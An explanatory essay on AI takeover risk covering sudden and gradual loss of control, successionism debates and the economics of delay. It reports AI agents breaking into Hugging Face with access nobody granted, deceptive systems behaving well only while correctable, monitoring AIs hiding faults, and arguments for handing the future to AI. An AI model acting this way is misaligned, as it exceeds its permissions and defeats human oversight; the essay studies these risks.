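A sudden takeover is more plausible if AI systems improve faster than people can respond. Good's intelligence explosion would be the extreme case. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, thinks such an explosion could begin once AI can do all the work of AI research. He thinks that within six months it could produce more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented nearly a decade ago.

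The result depends on whether new improvements become harder to find faster than the automated researchers become better at finding them. Suppose the first doubling of the systems' ability takes six months, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If q is 0.7, the total time for any number of doublings stays below

6 + 6q + 6q² + … = 6/(1 − q) = 20 months.

If q is 1.3, the tenth doubling alone takes 6 × 1.3⁹ months, or more than five years. Any real process would eventually run out of computers and electricity and stop doubling, but even a few quick doublings could leave governments far behind. Christiano calls the existing evidence very uncertain but thinks it suggests that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In November he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from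 a half two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

People might lose the ability to observe and correct AI systems before any system used force. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes Christiano's prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, forcing them to rely on AI to review other AI. If the reviewing system shares the fault it is supposed to find, or has a reason to hide it, its reports will look fine while the problem gets worse.

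### The gradual route

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes how humans could lose control without anyone seizing it. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. As machines took over the work, these institutions would need people less and have less reason to respond to what people want. Humans would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted by Chin and colleagues).

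Firms replace staff when machines do the job better or more cheaply. Staff who lose their wages also lose their influence, as customers, over what firms produce. Culture may change less visibly. Songs, beliefs and customs have always had to pass through human minds to spread, so ideas that were very harmful to the people who held them tended to die out with those people. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, kept them company and learned from one another's output, this check on harmful ideas would weaken.

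States would depend less on their citizens for money. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from people's work and 10% from firms that machines run. If half the workers go on strike, it loses 45% of its revenue. Once the proportions have reversed, the same strike costs it only 5%. The strikers have lost most of their bargaining power, even though the government is no crueller and the law on strikes may not have changed.

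Oil states show some of what can happen when a government can fund itself without taxing people's work. Several Persian Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway also has a lot of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens economically, if those institutions are already strong enough. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, which a fully automated state would not.

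Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy, culture and the state affect one another. People who are losing influence in the economy can now turn to the state, for instance by voting for a tax on automated firms. But those firms may eventually pay for most political campaigns, and voters may get their political views from the firms' AI systems. Some countries may also keep such taxes low for fear that the firms will move abroad.

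### Why no system needs a goal of its own

Imagine a town where a supermarket, a bank, a newspaper and the council each have an AI system that does exactly what its owner asks. The supermarket's system cuts costs by replacing the staff. The bank's system lends to automated shops because they repay more reliably than families. The newspaper's system writes whatever keeps people reading, and the council's system attracts businesses that pay more tax and need fewer schools. An inspector would find each system aligned with its owner. Yet the townspeople may end up with no work, no credit and a council with little reason to listen to them, though none of the owners asked for this.

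This route requires only systems that can replace people and competition that rewards replacing them, so it does not depend on step 3 of the argument, that artificial systems lack the biological limit on human values. Early farming spread in much the same way, through competition that few of the people involved would have chosen. The owners face this pressure too, since a supermarket that keeps its staff out of kindness may lose its customers to one that replaces them.

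At first, humanity may not lose control, because a human is still in charge of each system and power has only moved to the owners. But an owner has little power left if he cannot follow what his firm does and would go bankrupt if he overruled the system that runs it. A stronger reason to doubt that humans would lose control is that loyal AI systems would warn their owners. If the four owners asked where things were heading, their systems could tell them and help them negotiate an agreement to prevent it. This might work in a town, but it would be harder among rival states, where each would have to trust the others to hold back. Systems that could verify an agreement would make it easier.

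People might also hand over control deliberately. thezvi, in *AI #197*, describes a debate in late 2026 about whether to let a superintelligent system with good values run the future. Many participants opposed a handover but came to think there would be very strong pressure for one, because every known alternative looked worse in some way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a related point from Christiano's second lecture, that not using powerful AI would carry risks when other people, companies and countries were using it. For example, a general would struggle to wait an hour for a committee's decision if the enemy's machines made decisions in seconds.

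### Serving what people say they want

A single obedient assistant might also reduce a person's control over their own life. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, note that people's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which increasingly include AI. A system designed to satisfy intentions can change the world to fit them, or change the intentions so that they are easier to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable systems will tend to change people's intentions, even if the systems don't seek power or lie.

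People may not notice that they are losing control. Mitelut and colleagues draw on research in psychology and neuroscience that distinguishes feeling in control from causing what happens. They argue that the feeling evolved as a rough guide, based on seeing actions and results occur together, and that human biology doesn't guarantee its accuracy. For example, a man who accepts his AI assistant's film suggestion every evening feels that he chose the film, even if the assistant could have predicted the day before which one he would watch.

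Small accidents can narrow someone's choices. Suppose a woman likes two restaurants equally and always follows her assistant's advice. The assistant recommends each restaurant with a probability equal to its share of her past visits, starting from one visit to each. If it happens to recommend the Italian restaurant first, the chance that it recommends the same place next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and each further visit there raises the chance again. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, and the Italian restaurant's final share of her visits is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. So even though she likes both restaurants equally, there is a 50% chance that she'll end up going to one of them more than three quarters of the time.

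Mitelut and colleagues ran their own simulations, in which truthful systems recommended actions to simple artificial agents, and found that random biases could grow in a similar way. When the system could also affect the agents' values, it changed their goals drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the others acting on them. They suggest a fixed limit on how far an AI system may influence values. Real people are more complicated than these agents, since they get bored, argue with friends and sometimes do the opposite of what a machine suggests. The simulations show that such drift is possible but give little idea of how large it would be.

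Mitelut and colleagues argue that designers have to make people's control over their own lives a separate goal, even if one replies that a system that properly served people's intentions would also protect their intention to stay in control. Otherwise, they argue, the system will neglect this goal in favor of others that are easier to satisfy. If designers measure an assistant's success by how satisfied a person is at the end of the year, the assistant can score higher by changing what the person wants. It gains nothing by doing so if they measure how well it fulfilled the wishes the person had at the start of the year. Commercial products tend to resemble the first case, because companies measure whether their customers come back.

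### What could be undone

After a sudden takeover, recovery would depend on whether the machines still needed something that humans could withhold. A system that runs in a few data centres and relies on human engineers is vulnerable, even if it has broken into every computer in the world. Once it has copies in many countries, robots to maintain them and factories to build more robots, people can no longer realistically switch it off. They would then need help from other powerful machines, which might take control themselves after defeating the first ones. Death is the only irreversible loss, and Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon after if the planet became uninhabitable.

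Gradual losses would be easier to reverse at first, since people would still own property, vote and know how to do the work. The US Navy largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars when satellites made it seem unnecessary, then resumed in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. Resuming was easy because the books and people who had used the method at sea were still around. If surgeons stopped operating for fifty years, their successors would have the textbooks but nobody to show them how hard to press a scalpel.

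Turning back would also become harder. A country that removed AI from its hospitals and farms after a generation might have to accept many deaths, so its citizens could sensibly vote to keep the systems even if they regretted becoming dependent on them. Slowing down in the middle of a rapid acceleration would be hard for another reason. In the interview covered in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Christiano warns that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the methods for building it. The company would then have given up its lead without making anyone safer.

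Gradual replacement could also remove the obstacles to a sudden takeover. People who had already handed their armies, banks and power grids to obedient machines would have little left to defend themselves with if one widely used system turned out to have a goal of its own.

### How likely Christiano thinks a takeover is

When he joined the board in September 2026, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If the first year passed safely, these figures would imply a risk of about 6% in each of the following two years. He presented both estimates as statements of his beliefs, not as results of a model.

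In the first lecture, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk even within six to twelve months. He declined to calculate a probability because there are no comparable events to count. He compared the risk to a coin toss only for the case where the industry builds AI in the fastest and easiest way it can, which he does not expect. El Diario de Sonora left out this condition, making his estimate sound much worse than it was. But he added that the risk would remain exceptionally high with realistic policies, and that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

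A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This may not be as large an increase on September's 4% as the headline suggests, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in terms of ratios. Still, Christiano seems to have become more worried, since he called the previous three to six months extremely alarming and pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down.

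These are one person's judgements. Infobae relays Gizmodo's comment that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do so, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to leave it at that. Christiano runs such an organisation. But his opinion is worth more than most because he has access to people and information inside the industry, and some of the relevant evidence is not public. Others who have studied the question are less worried. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps of the argument and partly because he expects people to act against the danger.

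### Reasons to expect people to keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or a scientific breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

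Some researchers argue that inventing a technology is much quicker than putting it to use. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to change how their buildings were laid out and how their employees worked. Hospitals, banks and airlines have good reasons to be at least as slow with AI, since their mistakes are expensive or deadly. If adoption stays this slow, people will have time to notice and correct problems, however fast AI research advances.

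Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. However well a system reasons, it can affect the world only through the things it has access to, and people decide how much access to give it. Before anyone trusted a system with a factory, it would have to prove itself in less important work. A machine so literal-minded that it would kill to fill an order for paperclips would presumably have failed long before then. Companies can also limit the danger by restricting a system's access, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs, as engineers already do with other dangerous equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

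The 2026 incidents weaken part of this argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using access nobody had given them, so the caution of hospitals and banks would not have prevented it. But people stopped the attack, and Christiano himself described the harm from this and similar events as "very small-scale", according to BetaKit. Earlier testing would also be less likely to catch a deceptive system, which behaves well only while people can still correct it, than one that takes instructions too literally.

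Slow adoption gives people more time but does not rule out a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues could expect the same result even if replacing human workers took forty years. Much depends on whether human supervisors remain useful. If they catch errors that machines miss, firms will want to keep them, and people will retain some bargaining power. If they only approve what the system proposes, a competitor can save money by doing without them, unless the law requires a human.

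Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the scope of their claim in November 2025, in a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI soon surpassing humans and escaping their control. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do roughly everything people can, and that a system that capable would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, and that people should not let it make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagreed about how soon a system that capable might arrive.

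## Whether the future should stay under human values

The argument for caution assumes that losing human control of the world would be bad, but some people disagree. In September 2025, staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an invitation-only symposium in New York about building an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity, according to Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, Dan Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

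Disputes of this kind often mix up who makes the decisions, whose values and interests the decisions take into account, and how things turn out. None of these guarantees the others. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance makes all the decisions, but he is supposed to make them in the child's interest, and the child may end up poor even if he does.

| A possible future | Who decides | Whose values or interests count | Result |
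|---|---|---|---|
| People use machines that can suffer as unpaid workers | Humans | Humans' only | People are comfortable and the machines are miserable |
| Kind machines look after people much as people look after pets | Machines | Humans' and machines' | People are comfortable but have no say |
| A machine that wants only paperclips takes over | A machine | The machine's only | Nobody is left to enjoy anything |
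| Humans and machines live under one legal system | Both | Both | It depends on how they settle conflicts |

Someone can therefore dread the paperclips without believing that only humans should ever decide.

### Machines as heirs

The best-known image of the succession view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), in which intelligent machines inherit human culture instead of human genes. In a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he wrote that human genes, after competing with one another for four billion years, "have finally outsmarted themselves". He thought people should welcome being succeeded by these machines.

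Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, considers succession inevitable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or shared outlook guides humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. From these premises, he concludes that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by AI.

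The first premise gives his conclusion too little support, because people can hold back from a technology without agreeing on much else. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, yet three decades later nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. The last premise is doubtful for small differences in intelligence, since the cleverest people seldom rule. It is more plausible for large differences, such as the one between humans and chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to their forests.

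Even if succession is inevitable, it might be terrible, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly. He encourages people to view it positively because it would complete a very old human effort to understand the mind. He adds that, from the point of view of the universe, it would be a transition from things that copy themselves to things that are designed. Parents can have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, but designers who understood it could change it deliberately. Present AI systems don't fit this description very well, because engineers train them and then have to test them to find out what they have made.

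Sutton thinks it is up to people whether to regard AI systems as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship isn't enough to justify handing over power, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would calmly give power to a generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over the world, and that its present state is bad enough to make him open to change. Patel said that even a Russian who was tired of the tsar would have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it.

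Later in the conversation Sutton said that change should be voluntary, which is a demanding condition. It rules out a takeover by force. It is also hard to reconcile with his first premise, because if nobody speaks for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf. If a few companies handed over power, they would be imposing the change on almost everyone else.

Faggella's argument depends less on inevitability. He told the symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity is like a torch carrying this flame, and that AI might carry it much further. The argument requires AI systems to be conscious, which nobody knows how to establish. If people made way for machines that turned out to feel nothing, the consciousness he wants to preserve would be lost. Conscious machines could also exist alongside people, so the argument supports creating them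 more than it supports replacing people with them.

Some people hope to avoid the choice by becoming the successors themselves. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article in The Nation, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants and might survive through a "merge" with machines. The article argues that rich and poor would probably not both be able to merge, and that minds living as software would be so different from humans that they would be a new species. For anyone unable to merge, the result would be much the same as being succeeded by machines.

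### Whether human descendants would be any closer

Robin Hanson argues that the future would not share present values even without AI. His *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that human culture is very malleable, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, someone who lived to 80 would see as much change as now takes 4,000 years. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson had already concluded that faster change would leave older people sharing the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they disliked.

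Human bodies probably limit this drift. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* reproduces an exchange in which a sceptic tells Hanson that a core of values, such as the wish to be happy, has changed little. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than people do now. He may be right, but the ancients still fed their children and avoided pain, and people 4,000 years from now will presumably still need breathable air. The assumption about speed has a different weakness. It is hard to see what could accelerate the economy fiftyfold other than machines that do human work, and then the rapid drift would itself be largely a result of AI.

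Hanson also points out that anyone who is much more afraid of AI than of future people must think future people are far less likely to kill the generations before them, and he asks how sure anyone can be of that. History gives some grounds for confidence, since children have often rejected their parents' religion or politics, but generations have rarely set out to exterminate their parents.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premises. If the values of future humans would make the world worthless by present standards, that is a reason to influence those values too, and it doesn't make AI any less dangerous. Hanson replies that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values, and that even beings who wanted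 as much suffering as possible would be.

Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad after thinking it over. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning caused most changes in values. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what future people care about. Patel offered Sutton a compromise that might ease this worry, comparing AI to children whose parents teach them honesty without choosing their careers.

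Hanson also argues that AI systems are literally humanity's descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. In his view, engineers are now passing on laughter, art, law and friendship to machines, which will pass them on to later machines. He argues that natural selection favours creatures that are wary of rivals living alongside them but generous to descendants, even strange ones. He compares people who would stop AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

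Selection is a poor guide to what people should do. A chain letter gets copied more than most poems, but that is no reason to write one. Hanson's definition of "descendant" is also very broad. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he accepts that if someone kicks a pebble into another pebble, the second is technically a descendant, though not a valuable one. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most, need the most support, do the least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread. Machines that pushed human children aside would be bad heirs by the third standard. Hanson also grants that rivalry could make sense once people live both on Earth and in space. Many children alive today will probably live alongside very advanced AI, and their parents have reason to take the children's side.

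### What evolution does to the authority of human values

All these arguments presuppose that some human values are reliable. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that they aren't. Suppose a man discovers that someone gave him a pill designed to make him believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. Proponents of *evolutionary debunking arguments* reason similarly about values. They claim that natural selection shaped human values and favours whatever helps creatures to reproduce, whether or not it is morally correct. They conclude that people have no justification for these values.

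If this applied to all human values, nobody could say which values a machine should have. Engineers couldn't avoid the problem by telling the machine to follow the true moral theory, because their judgement that this is the right instruction would be just as suspect. Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible kind, and describe the whole approach as extremely controversial. But even a bad argument could matter in practice, because an AI system that first encountered it after release might change its values in response.

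A common reply is that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Learning where table manners came from doesn't show that they are mistaken. Dale and Saad doubt that this reply fully protects human values, partly because the claim that morality depends on attitudes might itself be open to debunking.

The argument that natural selection discredits all human values doesn't support handing the future to artificial successors. Training a network for high scores has no closer connection to moral truth than natural selection has. A network that learned its values from human writing would inherit them from people whose own values, according to the argument, have no reliable connection to moral truth.

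Narrower debunking arguments are more relevant, since some challenge people's preference for their own species without challenging concern for everyone's welfare. Dale and Saad imagine that people refuse to count the preferences of digital minds, and that this bias exists only because of the opportunities for cooperation that human ancestors had. In that case, the refusal might lose its justification. They favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. In a moral parliament, as philosophers usually describe it, rival moral views get seats in proportion to their plausibility, so no single view decides everything.

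*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that successionism may spread because it relieves this pain by making humanity's replacement seem heroic or inevitable. If that is right, the view's popularity is not evidence for it, but the arguments for it still need to be answered.

### Preferring humans because they are human

*It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that people need no justification for putting humans first, because every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere and human welfare is a good place to stop. On this view, knowledge matters because it improves people's lives or because they enjoy it, so a book of wonderful theorems in an empty universe would be worthless. Anyone who bases human worth on intelligence would have to accept that humans should give way to more intelligent machines. *Alignment and succession* similarly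 holds that people may have goals and defend their part of the universe without proving that this is best.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls himself a human chauvinist in *The Silent Consensus* but gives two reasons for his view. One is that humans built civilisation and are its stewards. The other is that a citizen doesn't lose his standing when his neighbour has better judgement, so he shouldn't lose it when a more intelligent machine arrives either.

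The point about standing is a strong reply to the claim that a superior being deserves to take over. A surgeon does not gain a right to her patient's house by being brilliant. The appeal to history is weaker, because most people alive today had no part in writing the laws or the symphonies. Standing protects both the people who run the world and the labourer who has no say in how they do it. But it protects him as an individual, and if it doesn't depend on intelligence, it might not be limited to humans either.

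One objection to favoring humans is that preferring one's own kind has an ugly history, including racism. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* replies that racism is wrong because it diminishes the dignity of other humans. This reply assumes that humans are the ones whose dignity counts. The paper also says that friendly aliens and many animals deserve concern because they have certain "people-y qualities". Machines could have such qualities too, so the disagreement over favoring humans is partly about what machines are like.

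Partiality usually has limits. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter rather than a stranger's, but he may not steal a stranger's kidney for her. Similarly, partiality can entitle humans to refuse to be replaced without entitling them to treat a suffering machine however they like. Appealing to partiality also gives opponents no reason to change their minds. A reader of *Alignment and succession* asked whether the founders of AI companies could use the same principle to protect their own plans.

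### What a world under other goals would contain

A more impartial argument for human control is that most other goals would lead to a world with nothing of value in it. The argument rests on three premises. A good future needs several ingredients, such as minds that can enjoy it and enough variety to be interesting. A powerful agent that doesn't care about these ingredients is unlikely to produce them by accident. And the goals of artificial systems will probably leave out at least one of these ingredients.

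The second premise could hold even if a machine with an empty goal created conscious workers, because the machine would give them good lives only if that helped its goal. If pain guided their work more efficiently than pleasure, the result could be worse than an empty universe. Christiano therefore thinks a system's preferences matter much more than what it experiences.

The third premise is the least certain. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often reach it by picturing a paperclip maximiser, a stereotype that assumes AI systems will have alien or random preferences. Some of its evidence for this is weak, such as a Twitter poll. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects systems that learn from human data to share most human social and moral concepts, even if they don't share human preferences, and thinks they will probably be conscious. That would make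 an utterly worthless future less likely, although systems can understand moral concepts such as kindness without acting on them.

In 2018 Christiano took a middle position, arguing that an AI system could have worthwhile values even if nobody had aligned it with human ones. He asked readers to imagine programmers who simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Nobody would have chosen these creatures' goals, yet many people would feel better about them than about a paperclip maximiser. Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling here, presumably because humans in the creatures' position would hope for the same generosity. One of his readers proposed handing control only to civilisations that would do the same for others.

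The plan is deliberately implausible, and running evolution again would recreate billions of years of hunger and disease. But it does show that an AI system could be worth having without being aligned with humans. Christiano guessed that the most valuable question in moral philosophy at the time was which AI systems would make good successors, and he thought hardly anyone had worked on it. He did not conclude that people should welcome whatever they happen to build.

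### A handover that cannot be undone

Someone who expects machines to be better rulers than humans still has a reason to wait. Suppose the future is worth 60 under human control, 100 under good successors and 0 under bad ones, and that there is a 70% chance the successors will be good. Handing over now is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average, which beats 60. But suppose people could first find out what the successors are like, and keep control if they are bad. The expected value would be

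0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88.

Waiting is therefore better unless it costs more than 18.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people can wait safely and learn something in the meantime. Learning is hard if a system behaves well only while people can correct it. Waiting can also harm people, such as patients whose diseases AI might have cured. And human control keeps the choice open only while people can change their minds and replace their rulers, which a dictator could prevent by using obedient machines to stay in power permanently.

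Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that nothing can impose its values on the future permanently. Any successful ruler, human or artificial, changes the world until its assumptions no longer fit, and rival factions form within it. The essay describes human values as a flawed reflection of a good process that created them and will outlast them. But the same process produced smallpox, so not everything it produces is good. And the instability of a machine government would not help humans if they were already extinct.

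### Machines with moral authority

The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold think safe machines will have to be better than people morally as well as intellectually. Humans do terrible things to each other and to animals, so a powerful machine that copied their conduct would be dangerous. Price and Vold see two difficulties. The first is how to tell machines what to look for when people are confused and divided about their own ideals. The second is what life would be like if this worked. People might live in what Price and Vold call a "well-curated moral zoo", where machines discouraged them from favouring their own group so smoothly that nobody noticed being constrained.

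Price and Vold give the example of a health service that lets an AI system allocate its resources. Patients might get fairer treatment, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. They conclude that machines with general intelligence will need moral authority too, and that this means a radical end to human exceptionalism.

How radical it would be to give machines authority depends on the kind of authority. A pharmacist can refuse to fill a dangerous prescription without running the patient's life. A machine that could refuse to help with a massacre would have a similarly limited power. It would need much more authority to decide how a country distributes its wealth, and the case for safety does not obviously require that.

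Some opponents of machine rule would reject it even if it produced better results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares it to autocracy in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*. Defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that autocracies make faster or better decisions than democracies. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and that the same holds for government by AI. He was responding to a report that rival executives were criticising the view, which they associated with Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems.

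His objection is about who decides, so showing that machines would be kind or wise doesn't answer it. It is most convincing if people have a say now. Few citizens have voted on what AI companies build, and thezvi wonders what democratic control of AI would mean in practice.

### Machines with interests of their own

The case for human control has so far mostly left out what people might owe the machines. Sutton has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating those systems and creating systems that threaten humanity. Many precautions that would be sensible with a dangerous tool, such as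 confining it, altering its values or switching it off, could be mistreatment if the system deserves moral consideration.

A reader of *It's OK to be biased towards humans* suggested that a well-aligned system would remove the conflict, because it would want only to serve and would decline any rights. But people might have trained the system to be content with serving, and a servant brought up to want nothing else can still be badly treated. It would be safer to judge the system's treatment by whether its life goes well than by whether it complains.

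Barnett would go further and give even unaligned AI systems a place in the legal system and, as with human children, some control over the future. The comparison with children is helpful up to a point. Children's interests count from birth, but they get a vote only after many years, during which adults come to know them and they learn to live with others. Adults also can't produce new voters overnight. If each copy of an AI system had a vote, a company could win every election in a country with 50 million voters by starting 60 million copies, which the same reader called ballot-stuffing.

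Copies of an artificial system might all be able to suffer, and if so, it would be wrong to ignore them. But a law can forbid cruelty to them without giving them votes, as laws already do for horses. Giving them a share in decisions would require a way to count minds that can multiply at will, and would be reasonable only if people had grounds to trust how those minds would use that power.

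## What caution in creating such systems requires

People would face fewer decisions about trusting such minds if they were careful about which ones they created, and when. Step 5 of the argument is that they ought to be careful. But a risk alone doesn't create a duty. A mother who drives her son to a swimming lesson exposes him to a small chance of death, and hardly anyone thinks they should stay at home. If she let him travel without a seat belt, though, people would blame her, because wearing one takes almost no effort and removes much of the danger. Anyone arguing for caution therefore has to identify a precaution that lowers the risk enough to justify its drawbacks.

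It is also more acceptable to risk one's own life, as a mountaineer does, than to risk other people's. If someone stores explosives next to a school, the parents can reasonably object even if nothing explodes. Companies that build very powerful AI are in the same position as the person storing explosives, since a permanent loss of control would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

### Playing with fire

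Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls creating agents much more intelligent than humans "playing with fire". He argues that humans have transformed the earth through their ability to plan, learn, communicate and cooperate, so creating non-human agents with far more of this ability should have dramatic effects, which people might not be able to control. He adds that an agent whose goals conflict with people's would work against their efforts to stop it, unlike radioactive waste from an industrial accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

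Some people support this view with an analogy. The fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, so if chimpanzees had been given the choice, they should have been careful about creating humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how they build AI.

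Carlsmith adds that similar caution would apply to creating new biological agents, human or not. Suppose geneticists could produce people who planned and persuaded ten times better than anyone alive. These people would feel hunger and love their children, and if step 2 is right, many of their values would be familiar. Everyone else would still have reason to worry, because rough equality of strength and needing each other's work seem to have protected people from one another at least as much as shared values have.

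Sharing a biology with a new agent is therefore not enough to make it safe, but the lack of a shared biology adds to the danger. It removes one reason to expect familiar goals, as well as biological limits on ability. By Carlsmith's figures, a brain runs on about 20 watts and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles in the same time. The geneticists' improved people would also take two decades to grow up, which would give everyone else time to get to know them.

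OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for "extreme caution", in an essay quoted by Common Dreams. One of his reasons, similar to step 3, is that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so people can't assume that it follows human principles by default.

### The price of waiting

The simplest precaution is to wait while researchers make the systems safer. Suppose a delay of T years lowers the chance of a catastrophe from p₁ to p₂, and each year of delay costs a share c of everything good that the future would otherwise contain. People who go ahead now can expect 1 − p₁ of that value, and people who wait can expect (1 − p₂)(1 − cT). Waiting is better if

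(1 − p₂)(1 − cT) > 1 − p₁.

For example, suppose two years of safety research would lower the risk from 10% to 8%. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.90. If each year of delay reduces the future's value by 0.5%, waiting is worth 0.92 × 0.99 = 0.911, so people should wait. If each year reduces it by 2%, waiting is worth only 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.883, and they should go ahead. The two options are equal when the annual loss is (p₁ − p₂)/(T(1 − p₂)), or about 1.1%, where p₁ and p₂ are the risks before and after the research and T is the delay in years.

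The right value for c depends on whose future counts. If people will be around for another 10,000 years and AI would improve each of those years equally, a one-year delay reduces the total benefit by about 0.01%, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. But an 85-year-old man has roughly a 10% chance of dying within the year. If he hopes that AI will cure what is killing him, a one-year delay reduces his expected gain by about 10%, and he should want to go ahead.

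Nobody knows p₁ or p₂ well enough to settle the matter by calculation. Waiting could even increase the risk if less careful developers took the lead.

### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption, while the expected loss of life is equivalent to 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, so it is worth doing. At an annual risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12% and people should stop at once.

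As people get richer, their lives become more valuable compared with further consumption. When a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, the 1% risk cancels out the gain and they should stop. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

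With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times higher but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and the total extinction risk would be 4%.

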